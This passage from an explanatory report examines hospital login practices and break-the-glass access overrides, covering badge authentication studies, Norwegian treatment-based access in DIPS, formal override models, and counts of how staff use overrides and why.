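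Because shared logins and a reluctance to log off were common before the change, the researchers based the 76 hours on how often clinicians said they would have logged in if they had followed the rules. The figure is therefore the time that full compliance would have taken, and clinicians probably never used much of that time to log in. Hospital leaders also chose busy units, where the benefit would be greatest. Three of the researchers worked for Imprivata, which makes the system, and a fourth advised the company. The study is better evidence of why staff kept sessions open than of how much time the badges saved. According to the study, most of the hospitals enforce timeouts of two, five or ten minutes, the range in which slow logins are most disruptive.

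Only one of these evaluations measured whether staff had stopped using each other's sessions. Fontaine, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a proximity card authentication system for health care settings*, surveyed staff in a birthing centre and an obstetrics clinic at the University of Michigan five months before and three months after card readers were installed on about 120 computers. The share of respondents who reported using a computer under someone else's login fell from 33.8% (24 of 71) to 6.1% (2 of 33), and the share who said that others had worked under their login fell from 31.0% to 6.1%.

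This is encouraging, but the first survey covered any past occurrence, while the second covered only the period since the card readers arrived, so some of the fall would have appeared even if behaviour hadn't changed. Fewer than half as many people answered the second survey, and because it was anonymous, nobody could check whether they were the same people. One respondent did say that the cards made her more likely to sign out, as one would hope, since getting back in takes only a tap.

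Staff with cards still had to type a password for the obstetrics program, which they used at almost every login, because it didn't support single sign-on. Some respondents also complained that the card readers were unreliable. Fontaine and colleagues suspect that cables were loose or that users didn't know each computer needed one typed login first. The hospital was satisfied enough to install 4,000 readers at about $80 each.

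Clinicians elsewhere seem to like badges too. In a survey of 303 clinicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, Thompson and colleagues found that 6% thought badge access impeded care, compared with 18% for passwords and 37% for a second proof of identity. The largest share, 43%, thought a computer that is always logged in impeded care. So the sessions kept open on the wards probably don't mean that staff want no login at all.

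### What faster logins leave unsolved

A badge tap makes logging out easier, but users still have to do it. It may also create a new version of the wrong-patient problem. Houston Methodist tells staff that after a tap the record system may resume where they left off, and a physician interviewed by Thompson and colleagues praised the same feature. Resuming the user's own session removes a colleague's patient from the screen, but a doctor who has moved to another bedside may get back the record of the patient she just left. None of the badge evaluations counted wrong-patient orders, so it isn't known whether they became less common.

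Heckle and Lutters (2007), in *Privacy Implications for Single Sign-on Authentication In a Hospital Environment*, describe an inherent tension between the strength of a login method and its effect on privacy, which they consider particularly acute for single sign-on. One reason is that a single login opens every program, so an abandoned session leaves them all open.

The Danish computer scientist Jakob Bardram tried to have the computer detect when a user left. Fontaine and colleagues cite his 2005 paper on "the trouble with login" for the idea that cards could ease both the delays and the sharing. Judge's lecture slides, *Medical Applications* (2009), describe the related hospital work, in which clinicians were logging in 20 to 30 times a day. Bardram and two colleagues held 12 workshops, mostly with clinicians, and built a prototype that combined a smart card with a system for tracking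 where people were. When a user inserted the card, the computer checked the probability that she was in the room. If it was high enough, she needed only the card, and otherwise she had to type a password. The system logged her out when she left the area.

The prototype dealt with users forgetting to log out, which badge taps don't. But a thief with a stolen card could get in by being in the same room as its owner or by faking her location. Bardram also concluded that logging people in because they were near a computer might not work in a real hospital, and that users should make some deliberate gesture to log in. He wanted a quick "shift user" command that would change the name on the session without changing the screen. This would suit the nurses who hand over a session as a courtesy, since the next person could carry on from the same screen under her own name.

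Continuous authentication goes further by checking who is using the computer after login, for example by camera or typing rhythm. In principle, this would detect the nurse using the previous shift's handheld, which neither a timer nor a location system would. But masks and gloves make people harder to recognise, and a false alarm in an emergency would do the same harm as a timeout. The badge studies did not test continuous authentication.

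These methods are also all designed for one person using a computer at a time. On a ward round, a doctor may read out results while a nurse types and a student scrolls. Heckle and Lutters later studied single sign-on in a regional hospital and found it poorly suited to such collaborative areas, according to the American study by Gellert and colleagues. Bardram saw the challenge as officially letting several people share one login through some kind of collective authentication. The log could then list everyone at the screen, but it wouldn't show which of them had asked to see the record.

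## What break-the-glass access is and how it works

A break-the-glass override lets users open a restricted record under their own name, whereas a student who borrows a doctor's password or a nurse who uses a colleague's open session reads it under someone else's. Once the user continues past the system's warning, the record opens without anyone's approval. The hospital can therefore let a doctor see a record at any hour without giving every doctor standing access to every record.

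### Three overrides with one name

Some overrides, known as emergency access, exist only for urgent treatment. HealtheConnections, for example, is a health information exchange in New York State, a network through which separate providers share records. Its users normally need the patient's consent. According to its *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions*, they may access records without consent only if the patient needs immediate medical attention and asking for consent would delay treatment and increase the risk to life or health.

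Self-authorised access, which Norwegians call *aktualisering*, is access that is lawful and normal from the user's point of view but that the access rules did not foresee and so could not handle (Hystad, 2014, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*). The surgical nurse who takes a family doctor's call about a woman discharged last week would use it.

A sensitive-chart warning depends on which record is opened, not on the situation. The hospital marks certain records, such as those of its own employees, and the system stops anyone outside the patient's care team, including people whose role would normally let them in. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes this kind of warning. The user has to authenticate again and document a specific business reason before the chart opens.

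In English, "break-the-glass" refers to several kinds of access. The New York exchange uses the term only for emergencies, while the AMA uses it for access to colleagues' charts. A hospital clinician interviewed for *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, a Swiss study, used it for opening another department's psychiatric files and gave an expert opinion and an emergency as valid reasons.

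This matters for anyone who wants to know whether staff overuse the function, because different things drive the count for each kind.

| Kind of override | What brings up the prompt | What pushes the count up |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency access | A user invokes it for urgent treatment | Emergencies, and routine work by people with no easier way in |
| Self-authorised access | No rule connects the user to the patient | Patients and staff moving between departments, and rules that are out of date |
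| Sensitive-chart warning | The hospital has marked the record | More marked records |

In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used self-authorised access 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times. A count of "break-the-glass events" there could correctly be 67 or 54,163, depending on whether it includes self-authorised access. A hospital that extends its sensitive-chart warning from employees to their spouses and children will also record more overrides, even if staff work the same way as before.

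Overuse means that staff use an override for routine work, or use it more often than anyone can review. Thousands of uses of an emergency override would be a clear sign of routine use. Self-authorised access is partly meant for routine work, so the main concern there is whether anyone can keep up with reviewing the log.

Staff may not know the difference between kinds of access even when each has its own name. Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts and found that staff knew too little about normal, self-authorised and emergency access, and about when to use each.

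### What US law leaves open

The Security Rule lets hospitals meet its emergency provision without an override, and sensitive-chart warnings have even less legal backing. According to the AMA, HIPAA's privacy rule does not specifically require hospitals to put extra restrictions on the records of employees and their immediate families. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to limit access to those who need it, but they can do that without these warnings. State law may add restrictions, as may federal rules on behavioural health and substance use records.

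The AMA objects to marking every employee's chart because many employees get their care where they work, and the warning slows down the clinicians who treat them. It instead recommends marking only the charts of employees who ask for it. This would greatly reduce the number of prompts, but an employee who doesn't know that colleagues can look her up may not think to ask.

### How the Norwegian system DIPS does it

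Hystad describes how treatment-based access worked in 2014 in the system made by DIPS, the largest supplier of electronic records to Norwegian hospitals. The process had three stages, and a user reached a later stage only if the earlier ones didn't open the record.

When a user tries to open a patient's record, DIPS first checks for a treatment relationship by going through 16 standard situations. For example, the patient may be admitted to a unit where the user has access, have an appointment there, be on the operating list or have a referral waiting for assessment. The user may also be the patient's primary contact or be responsible for the treatment. If any of the 16 situations applies, the record opens without a prompt, and the user's role determines which kinds of document she can see.

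If none applies, she can use self-authorised access, which DIPS calls the green light. She picks a reason from a list, the record opens, and the system enters the access in a separate log. The standard list has 15 reasons, and each hospital decides which roles can choose which. They include an enquiry from the patient's clinician (the family doctor's phone call), a consultation in another department, teaching, research, quality control and IT work. Almost all the reasons cover everyday hospital work. The exception is for opening a record that the patient has had blocked, in what the list calls *nødverge* (strictly, self-defence).

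The blue light is a form of emergency access that opens nearly all of a patient's medical data. The hospital decides who has it. Users must write their reason in their own words because there is no list of reasons to choose from, and a separate log records each use. A hospital can withhold certain types of document and decide which psychiatric notes staff in other departments can see.

Patients can also have all or part of their record blocked, for particular users or for everyone, either for a set period or permanently. A block overrides the other access rules, though a hospital can let some users open blocked documents for safety reasons.

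Norwegian hospitals must follow up every use of emergency access, and a separate log makes those uses easier to find. If the 67 emergencies in central Norway had been logged with the 54,096 other overrides, reviewers would have had to pick them out first. Those hospitals used another company's system, but it had the same two kinds of override. The separation works only if staff choose the right light, so the Auditor General's finding is worrying.

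### What the designer has to decide

A hospital has to settle six things before it installs an override, and each choice affects how staff will use it.

The New York exchange has some of the strictest rules on who may use break-the-glass access. An organisation qualifies only if it routinely handles medical emergencies, and its administrator must approve each user. Each user must be a licensed practitioner or an emergency medical technician, or act under the immediate direction of one. A nurse who uses the override must record which practitioner authorised it. Rules like these limit use, but when no authorised user is present, staff may borrow an absent colleague's login.

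The blue light override opens most of the record at once. Hystad notes that other systems open one part at a time, so the user has to repeat the override to see more. Repeating it limits what she sees by accident and gives reviewers a more detailed log, but it also slows her down during an emergency.

Many systems end break-the-glass access after a set time. Without a limit, a single emergency would give the doctor access to that patient's record indefinitely.

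Picking a reason for the override from a list is quick and makes the reasons easy to count, while free text can describe a case that the list's designer didn't think of. Some systems also ask for the password again, because sessions are left open on many wards. If Dr Lind is using a session that Dr Holm left open, she can't override anything in his name without his password.

An organisation that uses the New York override must notify the patient within ten days and explain how to request the audit log. Patients can often spot a false emergency because they usually know whether they were in hospital at the time. But notifying patients is practical only when the override is rare. The eight Norwegian hospitals would have had to send about 54,000 letters in a month if they had notified patients of self-authorised access.

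*Who reviews it.* HealtheConnections audits every use. Hospitals with a busy override have to choose which uses to look at.

### A formal model

In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (2010), Ferreira worked out how to add break-the-glass access to role-based access control. She first assembled 41 access rules from legislation, a European standard, and research with clinicians and patients. Role-based control could express 39 of them once she allowed rules to include obligations, which are actions the system must take when it applies a rule. Of the remaining two, one let a privileged professional break the glass in an emergency, and the other let that professional then read the record.

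The trouble is that ordinary role-based control gives only two answers. The software passes three things to a checking function, the user's session, the operation she wants and the record she wants it on, and gets back "grant" or "deny". It has no way to answer "not unless you insist", and it doesn't remember whether anyone has insisted already. Ferreira added a third answer and a memory. For each glass, the system stores whether it is intact or broken. The answers are then:

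- **Grant**, if a rule gives the role this operation outright, or gives it on condition that the glass is broken and the glass is broken.
- **May break**, if the glass is intact and the role has permission to break it.
- **Deny**, in all other cases.

Her example policy uses abstract symbols. With hospital roles in their place, it looks like this.

| Role | Operation | On | Condition | Obligations |
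|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Read | Record | None | None |
| On-call doctor | Read | Record | Glass broken | None |
| On-call doctor | Break the glass for reading | Record | None | Notify manager, write to audit log, restore glass after 30 minutes |
| Ward nurse | Read | Record | Glass broken | Write to audit log |
| Privacy officer | Restore the glass | Glass | None | None |

Suppose the on-call doctor requests the record at 02:00. No rule gives her direct access and the glass is intact, so the system returns "may break". The application asks whether she wants to break the glass, and she confirms. The system marks the glass as broken, notifies the manager and writes to the log. When she requests the record again, the system returns "grant". At 02:30 the system restores the glass, and she would have to break it again to continue.

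At 01:50 the system refuses the ward nurse access and doesn't offer her the option to break the glass, because no rule allows her to. At 02:10 she can read the record, because the doctor has broken the glass for her too. Ferreira intended this, and compares it to a hotel fire door, where one guest breaks the glass and everyone can leave. This makes sense for a team treating one patient, but it also lets a nurse who is only curious read the record for half an hour without giving a reason, and the manager receives the doctor's name instead of the nurse's.

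The person who writes the policy can prevent this by making the glass narrower. Ferreira lets each glass depend on any combination of role, operation, record and time. A glass could cover one role reading one record for 30 minutes, or every role and operation on that record for a day. The daily version is simple, but a glass that a doctor broke at 23:55 would be restored five minutes later, at midnight. The system can also restore a glass after a set number of accesses, or leave it broken until someone with the right permission restores it.

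The example has another weakness in its second row. The policy requires the system to write to the audit log when the on-call doctor breaks the glass, but not when she reads the record afterwards. If the hospital relied on these rules alone, the log would show that she had gained access but not what she had read. Adding a logging obligation to that row would fix this.

Ferreira's model is useful mainly because it makes such choices visible before anyone installs the software. It can guarantee that the manager gets a message, but not that the manager reads it or can tell whether there was an emergency. She later built a prototype and ran a pilot on reports containing genetic information, which produced some of the few published counts of how people use an override.

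### Allow first, check afterwards

Before Ferreira formalised the override, Dean Povey, a computer scientist in Brisbane, proposed the idea behind it in 1999 under the name "optimistic security". This approach assumes that most requests are legitimate and deals with the others later. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of an employee with a deadline who arrives early and can't print, because someone has changed the printer's settings and the administrator isn't in. Normally nobody would want her to edit those settings, but that morning it would be sensible to let her.

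Povey sorts user actions into legitimate ones, which the system explicitly allows; dangerous ones, which it forbids; and questionable ones, which may be fine but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Conventional systems block questionable actions, while an optimistic system allows and logs them. An administrator later decides whether each one was reasonable and, if not, can reverse it, warn or punish the user, or withdraw the privilege.

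Povey states the three assumptions behind this: users can generally be trusted, they will rarely need to do questionable things, and an administrator can repair the damage when they do. Hospitals can probably rely on the first for most staff. The Norwegian counts show that the second is wrong for self-authorised access but holds quite well for emergency access.

The third assumption is the most difficult. Povey's rules allow an action only if a matching action can return any changed data to a valid state, and the system must log whatever it would need to reverse the change. This works when a doctor enters the wrong blood type in a chart, provided someone notices in time, but it works less well for drug orders because the software can't undo a dose the patient has already taken.

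Povey's rule doesn't work for reading. A nurse who opens her neighbour's psychiatric notes passes his test automatically because she has changed no data and there is nothing to restore, but she now knows what the notes say. Povey built on earlier work by David Clark and David Wilson, who argued that commercial systems mainly need to keep their data correct, whereas military ones mainly need to prevent disclosure. A hospital needs both. Povey suggested health care as a good setting for the optimistic approach because the work is collaborative and urgent, and planned to "clean up the mess later". That is reasonable advice for changes to a record, but it gives little protection against improper reading.

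Povey's prototype had a related problem. If a user loosened the permissions on an important file, such as the one holding passwords, the administrator could tighten them again but could never be sure what the user had done in the meantime.

A hospital may be unable to undo a disclosure, but it can require whoever viewed the record to justify the access. *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, proposes a system that checks little beyond the user's identity in advance. Auditors later pick accesses from the log and ask for a justification. In one example, a patient, Alice, lets Dr David show her file to other doctors for a second opinion, and he logs her permission. If the privacy officer asks why another doctor saw the file, David submits a formal proof that uses the log entry as evidence, and a program checks the proof.

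This is a stronger test than a typed reason, since anyone can type "second opinion". But it depends on someone having logged the evidence at the time, which is unlikely in an emergency. The proposal was also worked through as a scenario, not tested with real staff. Peisert and Bishop (2010) continued this line of work in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, extending break-the-glass techniques because they still saw gaps in them.

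### Making misuse a bad bet

When an improper access can't be reversed, the hospital has to discourage it beforehand. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to analyse a scheme for companies in which employees start with basic access and can raise it themselves without approval. The company audits these decisions afterwards and penalises abuse. Zhao and Johnson conclude that the scheme can keep employees from having either too much access or too little. *A Longer Leash*, an article from Tuck, the business school where Johnson taught, cites a 2008 study of a bank where 50 to 90 per cent of employees had more access than they should.

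A simple calculation shows why the number of overrides matters. Suppose misuse is worth *b* to an employee, reviewers check a share *p* of all overrides, and the penalty is *F* when they find misuse. The penalty deters misuse only if *p* × *F* is greater than *b*. If the hospital can review 100 overrides a month and staff make 200, *p* is one half. If they make 10,000, *p* is one in 100, and the penalty would have to be 50 times as heavy to have the same effect. Dismissal is about the heaviest penalty an employer can impose, so a hospital with many overrides soon cannot raise the penalty enough to compensate. The calculation also overstates deterrence, because it assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it.

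Heavier penalties have a downside in hospitals, too. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from doing so.

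Zhao and Johnson also advise against using their scheme for a company's most sensitive information, according to Tuck. Hospitals can't fully follow this advice, because psychiatric notes are among their most sensitive records and a doctor treating an overdose may need them immediately.

### Full privileges for one action

Hassidim and colleagues surveyed Israeli health workers about password sharing and proposed an override meant to address the reasons respondents gave for it. Every role in the record system would have an extra option that grants the highest privileges for a single action. Using it would notify the senior physician or the security officer. Junior staff could then make urgent, life-saving decisions without tricking the system, and a senior would supervise them afterwards.

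An intern on call at night who isn't allowed to order a certain drug might currently use a resident's password, and the log would then show an ordinary order by the resident. With the proposed option, the log would show the intern's name and that he went beyond his role, and the resident would find out about the order without having shared a password. The intern's extra privileges would end once he placed the order, whereas a shared password works until its owner changes it.

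The proposal is one paragraph long, and nobody tested it in the study. It doesn't define an action, which could mean opening one document or exporting a thousand records. It also goes further than most overrides, because the highest privileges presumably include changing the record and ordering treatment, whereas Ferreira's clinicians wanted break-the-glass access to be read-only. A student without an account still couldn't use it. If an intern needs the option 15 times a night, the senior will get 15 messages and may stop reading them. A hospital could partly solve this by adding an action to the intern's role if it appears in the messages every night.

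### Does an easy override invite use?

One objection to all these designs is that people will use an override more if it is easy. Norwegian staff used the override for everyday work about 800 times as often as the one for emergencies, which is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it, because everyday exceptions are also far more common than emergencies. Hystad, drawing on Røstad's earlier thesis, considers exceptions a poor solution for security because the hospital loses control over where information goes.

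But making an override harder to use, or asking staff to use it less, doesn't remove their reasons for using it. Sørlandet hospital trust in southern Norway introduced treatment-based access in 2012. DIPS couldn't match access to the way all the trust's staff worked, so many had to use the overrides often, which they complained was cumbersome. According to Hystad, the trust responded by giving staff wider standing access than it had originally wanted. This would have reduced the number of overrides, but only because staff could now open more records without giving a reason.

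Røstad preferred to handle predictable exceptions within the normal rules and keep the override for the rest. At Sørlandet, this would have meant identifying the most common green-light reasons and giving access automatically in those situations, such as when a ward asks a specialist from another department to see a patient. The specialist would get that patient's record without a prompt, and the trust wouldn't have to open the whole ward's records to her. This takes more work than widening a role, because someone has to register the request before she arrives.

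## How often overrides are used, by whom and for what

Røstad wanted ordinary access rules to cover most of the cases that overrides handle. Whether this is possible depends on how often staff use overrides and what for. A few hospitals have counted overrides, all in Norway except for one pilot in Porto, and the most recent count covers September 2013.

Overuse can mean that staff use an override for the wrong purpose, that they use it more often than anyone can review, or that it accounts for a large share of all record openings. These problems don't always occur together. If a few secretaries used an emergency override ten times a month to print letters, the purpose would be wrong, but a reviewer could read every entry in a few minutes.

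### One record opening in six

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, for one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff made 54,096 self-authorised accesses, reported as 17% of all record openings, and 67 emergency accesses, reported as 0.07%. These percentages can't share a denominator. If 54,096 is 17%, staff opened records about 318,000 times, and 67 is 0.02% of that. If 67 is 0.07%, they opened records only about 96,000 times, and more than half of those openings were self-authorised. One of the percentages is probably wrong or refers to a different total, but emergency access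 was extremely rare either way.

Self-authorised access was similarly common at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo. A 2008 project there found that it accounted for about 15% of all the documents staff opened to read or write, according to Hystad. This measure is slightly different because it counts documents, and a user may read several each time she opens a record. If staff with ordinary access read twice as many documents per opening as staff who authorised themselves, 15% of documents would correspond to about 26% of openings.

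The share of overrides depends partly on how strict the ordinary rules are, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that staff are careless. A hospital that lets every doctor open every record will log no overrides. Andresen (2011), in *Tilgang til og videreformidling av helseopplysninger*, distinguishes between access failures where a user can open a record she has no right to see and those where a user with a legitimate need can't open the record. In a large hospital with role-based access, reducing one type tends to increase the other. Self-authorised access lets the hospital narrow its roles, because staff who then lack access can still open a record, and the system logs it when they do. On this view, some of the 17% results from not giving everyone standing access.

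Norwegian hospitals seem to have given some staff too little access and others too much. In the survey of 395 Norwegian staff that Hystad cites on the effects of logging, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing a task. In the Oslo University Hospital survey, 51.9% agreed at least partly that they could open confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. Both surveys relied on what staff said about their own access, which they may not know precisely, but a hospital could plausibly be too strict with some staff and too lax with others.

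Override counts also miss staff who needed a record and gave up. In a third Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 37% of 206 hospital staff said that access control led them to put off work, and 25% said they had not looked at a patient's record before providing care. The survey didn't establish why, although respondents complained that logging in took too long. A hospital could have fewer overrides than another because its staff more often did without the information.

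### Secretaries more than doctors

Hystad broke the numbers down further for Sørlandet hospital trust, which switched to treatment-based access in October 2012. The trust's system manager extracted anonymised override logs for August and September 2013. Over those two months, staff used overrides 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day. The thesis also describes these as record lookups. One self-authorisation lasts a day unless the user changes the setting, so it may have covered several lookups, and staff may have chosen a reason somewhat less often than the total suggests.

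The table shows eight of the 12 job titles that Hystad lists as having the highest average number of uses. The last column is the average multiplied by the number of staff.

| Job title | Staff | Average uses in two months | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 19 | 47.1 | 900 |
| Administrative officers | 115 | 43.0 | 4,900 |
| Audiographers | 16 | 27.4 | 440 |
| Medical students with a licence | 5 | 21.0 | 105 |
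| Secretaries | 588 | 19.9 | 11,700 |
| Unit managers | 131 | 11.4 | 1,500 |
| Senior physicians | 452 | 7.6 | 3,400 |
| Doctors in specialist training | 278 | 7.0 | 1,900 |

Secretaries accounted for about 35% of all overrides, and secretaries and administrative officers together accounted for half. The two groups of doctors accounted for 16%. The average secretary used an override about once every three days, but a few may have needed one throughout the day. A few heavy users can skew the average even more in small groups. Two or three busy people could have produced most of the skilled workers' 900 uses.

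Nurses were by far the largest profession at the trust, with 2,401 users, but they are missing from Hystad's list. The 12 job titles on it account for about 25,500 overrides, which leaves about 8,100 for everyone else. Even if nurses made all of these, they would have averaged fewer than four each over the two months.

The figure for nurses is probably low because a ward nurse mostly opens the records of patients on her ward, and their admission already gives her access. A secretary may handle a record weeks before the patient arrives or after he has gone home, when no current treatment connects her to him. The low figure also fits the suggestion by Hassidim and colleagues that hospitals can match permissions to nurses' duties fairly exactly.

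These numbers are based on user accounts, and an account's owner may not be the person who used it. Riksrevisjonen found that staff had lent each other usernames and passwords at two of the four hospital trusts it examined. If this also happened at Sørlandet, secretaries may have made some of the overrides attributed to doctors, or the other way round. Lending would have to be very common, however, to reverse the gap between 19.9 and 7.6.

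### Letters, phone calls and quality checks

The same two months of logs show which reason users gave.

| Reason | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents ordered by public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
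| Patient notified to the hospital | 1,410 | 4.2% |
| External test result or note to assess | 1,315 | 3.9% |
| Consultation in another department | 591 | 1.8% |
| Enquiry from the patient's relatives | 512 | 1.5% |
| Research | 362 | 1.1% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| Patient's request to see the record | 91 | 0.3% |
| IT work | 42 | 0.1% |

About 44% of the overrides involved giving information to someone who had asked for it, such as a family doctor, a patient, a relative or an insurance company. Staff have to do this work, usually by a certain date, but it is rarely medically urgent. Emergency access, the only entry in the table reserved for urgent treatment, accounted for one use in 187.

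The biggest category, quality assurance, is harder to interpret. Staff recorded it as their reason about 164 times a day, which is a lot for a hospital trust whose main work is treating patients. Secretaries and administrative officers may routinely check that records are complete, or staff may use the label for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. In the Rikshospitalet project, a third of the most frequent users of self-authorised access didn't deliberately choose a reason.

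Hystad also ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of users answered several rounds of questionnaires and then ranked the problems they had named. Their top two complaints were that too few situations opened a record automatically and that the list of reasons often lacked the real one, followed by the possibility of picking a wrong reason. They also thought they had to use the override too often, for instance to check a test result, print something for a family doctor or deal with a patient whose treatment had ended. Agreement was weak, at 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Hystad had used the override logs to help select the panel, so it probably included a larger share of frequent users than a random sample of staff would have.

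The stated reasons and the job titles, which come from different fields in the log, both indicate that most overrides at Sørlandet weren't for urgent care. The reasons table alone could understate urgent use, because a doctor treating an urgent case might have picked a routine reason if that was quicker. But secretaries and administrative officers, who don't treat emergencies, made about half of all the overrides. The table isn't reliable enough for finer distinctions, such as between research and quality assurance.

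This is consistent with the purpose of self-authorised access, which has been criticised because so much ordinary work had to go through it.

In Ferreira's Porto pilot, a prompt asked users opening reports with genetic information to pick a reason from a list or write their own. She analysed 562 selected reasons and 184 written ones. Written reasons made up between a quarter and a third of the total, depending on whether the 562 include them. Users who wrote their own either found that the list didn't suit them or didn't bother to read it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Norwegian ones, because they depend on which reports the hospital marks as sensitive.

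### Why emergency counts vary

Sørlandet had 180 emergency accesses in two months, or about 90 a month, compared with 67 a month across all eight hospitals in central Norway. The difference could reflect more emergencies, different settings or staff choosing the wrong override, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. Data from two other Norwegian hospital organisations suggest that the settings matter a great deal.

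Andresen interviewed staff responsible for security and log checks at an unnamed trust where emergency access was the only override. Anyone who needed a record they couldn't open under the ordinary rules had to use it, both in emergencies and for routine tasks, such as when a patient had lost a letter. The trust was supposed to follow up every use as a departure from normal procedure, but found there were too many to do this systematically. It planned to add self-authorised access, hoping that routine work would move there and leave few enough emergency uses to follow up more closely.

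According to Hystad, Oslo University Hospital decided not to use emergency access when it was preparing to introduce the DIPS record system in 2014, as Norwegian trusts could decide for themselves whether they needed it. Its count of overrides would therefore be zero, although its doctors treat emergencies every day.

An emergency override therefore seems to stay rare only if staff have another way to do routine work. This is an inference from a few hospitals rather than a tested result. Andresen describes the unnamed trust's plan but not whether it worked, and none of these hospitals compared the same staff with and without a second override. Still, a secretary who needs a record to answer an insurer will use the emergency override if nothing else opens it.

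### More than anyone could review

Staff at the eight hospitals in central Norway used self-authorised access about 1,800 times a day. Røstad and Edsberg judged that auditing the log they studied for misuse was not feasible, partly because of its size and partly because the reasons in it were predefined or uninformative. Staff at Sørlandet used self-authorised access 550 times a day, which Hystad thought must also be hard to follow up. The trust had only three emergency accesses a day, which one person could check.

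*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a report from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, simulated the auditing of override logs for a fictional hospital. In the simulation, auditing every entry was unfeasible at a large hospital with role-based access, and checking even a few per cent was a very large job. The result depends on the simulated scenarios, but the real counts support it.

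Andresen describes the risk that self-authorisation becomes too common to check. As a hospital narrows its standing access, more cases go through self-authorisation and are logged for later review, until there are too many entries to review in any meaningful way. Staff then still have to click through the prompt, but patients get little of the protection that was meant to justify it.

### Would ordinary rules reduce the number?

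A hospital could reduce the number by turning common reasons into rules. Røstad took a step in this direction by proposing six new reasons for self-authorised access:

- referrals from physicians
- handing over information to another hospital or clinician on request
- requests from a patient or next of kin
- releasing information to insurers, legal bodies or complaints bodies
- outpatient visits
- patients on the ward whom the administrative system has registered wrongly

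By the time of Hystad's study, DIPS included equivalents of Røstad's first four proposals as standard, but staff at Sørlandet still used overrides more than 16,000 times a month. A better list of reasons was unlikely to reduce the number much, because a secretary who can describe her access more accurately still has to use the override. Only a rule that opens the record automatically removes the prompt. DIPS had such a rule for outpatient visits, which was Røstad's fifth proposal. No rule can deal with the sixth, because a rule depends on the registration that is wrong.

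The Norwegian simulation predicted that switching from role-based to treatment-based access would probably improve matters and save staff considerable time on unblocking records. Sørlandet had made that switch and, after staff complained, had also widened their standing access, but it still logged 550 overrides a day. The switch may nevertheless have helped, since the trust may have had far more overrides under a stricter version of its old system. The figures from central Norway are a poor comparison because they come from other hospitals with another supplier's software. To find out whether a change in access rules helps, a hospital would have to count overrides in the same departments before and after the change, along with total record openings. Neither Røstad's nor Hystad's figures allow this comparison.

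The table of reasons allows a rough estimate of how much rules could achieve at Sørlandet. A rule has to rely on information already in the system, such as an appointment or a referral. Four of the reasons come with a similar event. Insurers' requests for documents and external test results arrive in writing, departments have to request consultations, and the hospital is told about notified patients before they arrive. The hospital could cover a fifth reason, follow-up work, by leaving access open for some time after discharge. These five reasons account for 12,535 uses, or 37% of the total.

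Enquiries from clinicians, patients and relatives make up another 31%. Many of these probably arrive by phone, and the system has no record of the calls. A secretary could register each call so that a rule could open the record, but this would take at least as long as choosing "enquiry from the patient" from a list. Andresen similarly argues that an override is more suitable when a relative calls with a question, because treating the answer as a decision about the patient's care stretches the idea of a decision too far.

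Quality assurance accounts for a further 30%, and what a hospital could do about it depends on what staff were actually doing. Research, patients' own requests, IT work and emergencies make up the last 2%. So if the trust wrote perfect rules for all five suitable reasons and changed nothing else, about 21,000 overrides would remain, or 345 a day. That would be a real improvement for staff, but the log would still be too long to read in full.

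Access rules also have side effects. For example, extending access after discharge would help the secretary who has to finish a letter, but it would also leave the record open to colleagues who have no such need. Andresen warns that when no existing decision opens a record that staff legitimately need, they may invent one to get access, which would put a false entry in the patient's record in place of an honest override.

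Sørlandet already had a milder version of this. When a psychiatric department referred a patient to a medical or surgical one, the recipient could open the electronic referral but not the psychiatric document attached to it. Hystad explains that staff therefore sent the document separately to the recipient's work group in DIPS, where an existing rule opens any document awaiting the user's action. The recipient could then read it without an override, so the override log would not show that the access rules had failed. If staff forgot to send the document, the recipient might treat the patient without it. The users on Hystad's panel ranked fixing this problem highest among possible improvements.

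### Learning the rules from the log

A hospital can use its override log to find out which access rules are missing. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log were a starting point for working out how to meet staff's needs without overrides. They thought log analysis could be very useful for this if systems recorded accesses in a more structured and detailed way.

Later research has tried to automate the process. *A Framework for the Automatic Discovery of Policy from Healthcare Access Logs*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, notes that access control and auditing are sound in theory and work in other industries. It argues that they fall short in health care because hospitals are so complex that nobody has had a feasible way to produce the policies these tools need.

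A simple version of such a method could group past overrides by the user's role, department and stated reason, and by the patient's status. It could then look for large groups that involve many different users, since one person's habit is a poor basis for a rule. Suppose it finds that the five secretaries in the orthopaedic clinic used an override for 60 patients in a month, and that 50 of these had gone home within the previous two weeks. It could propose that secretaries keep access to their clinic's patients for two weeks after discharge.

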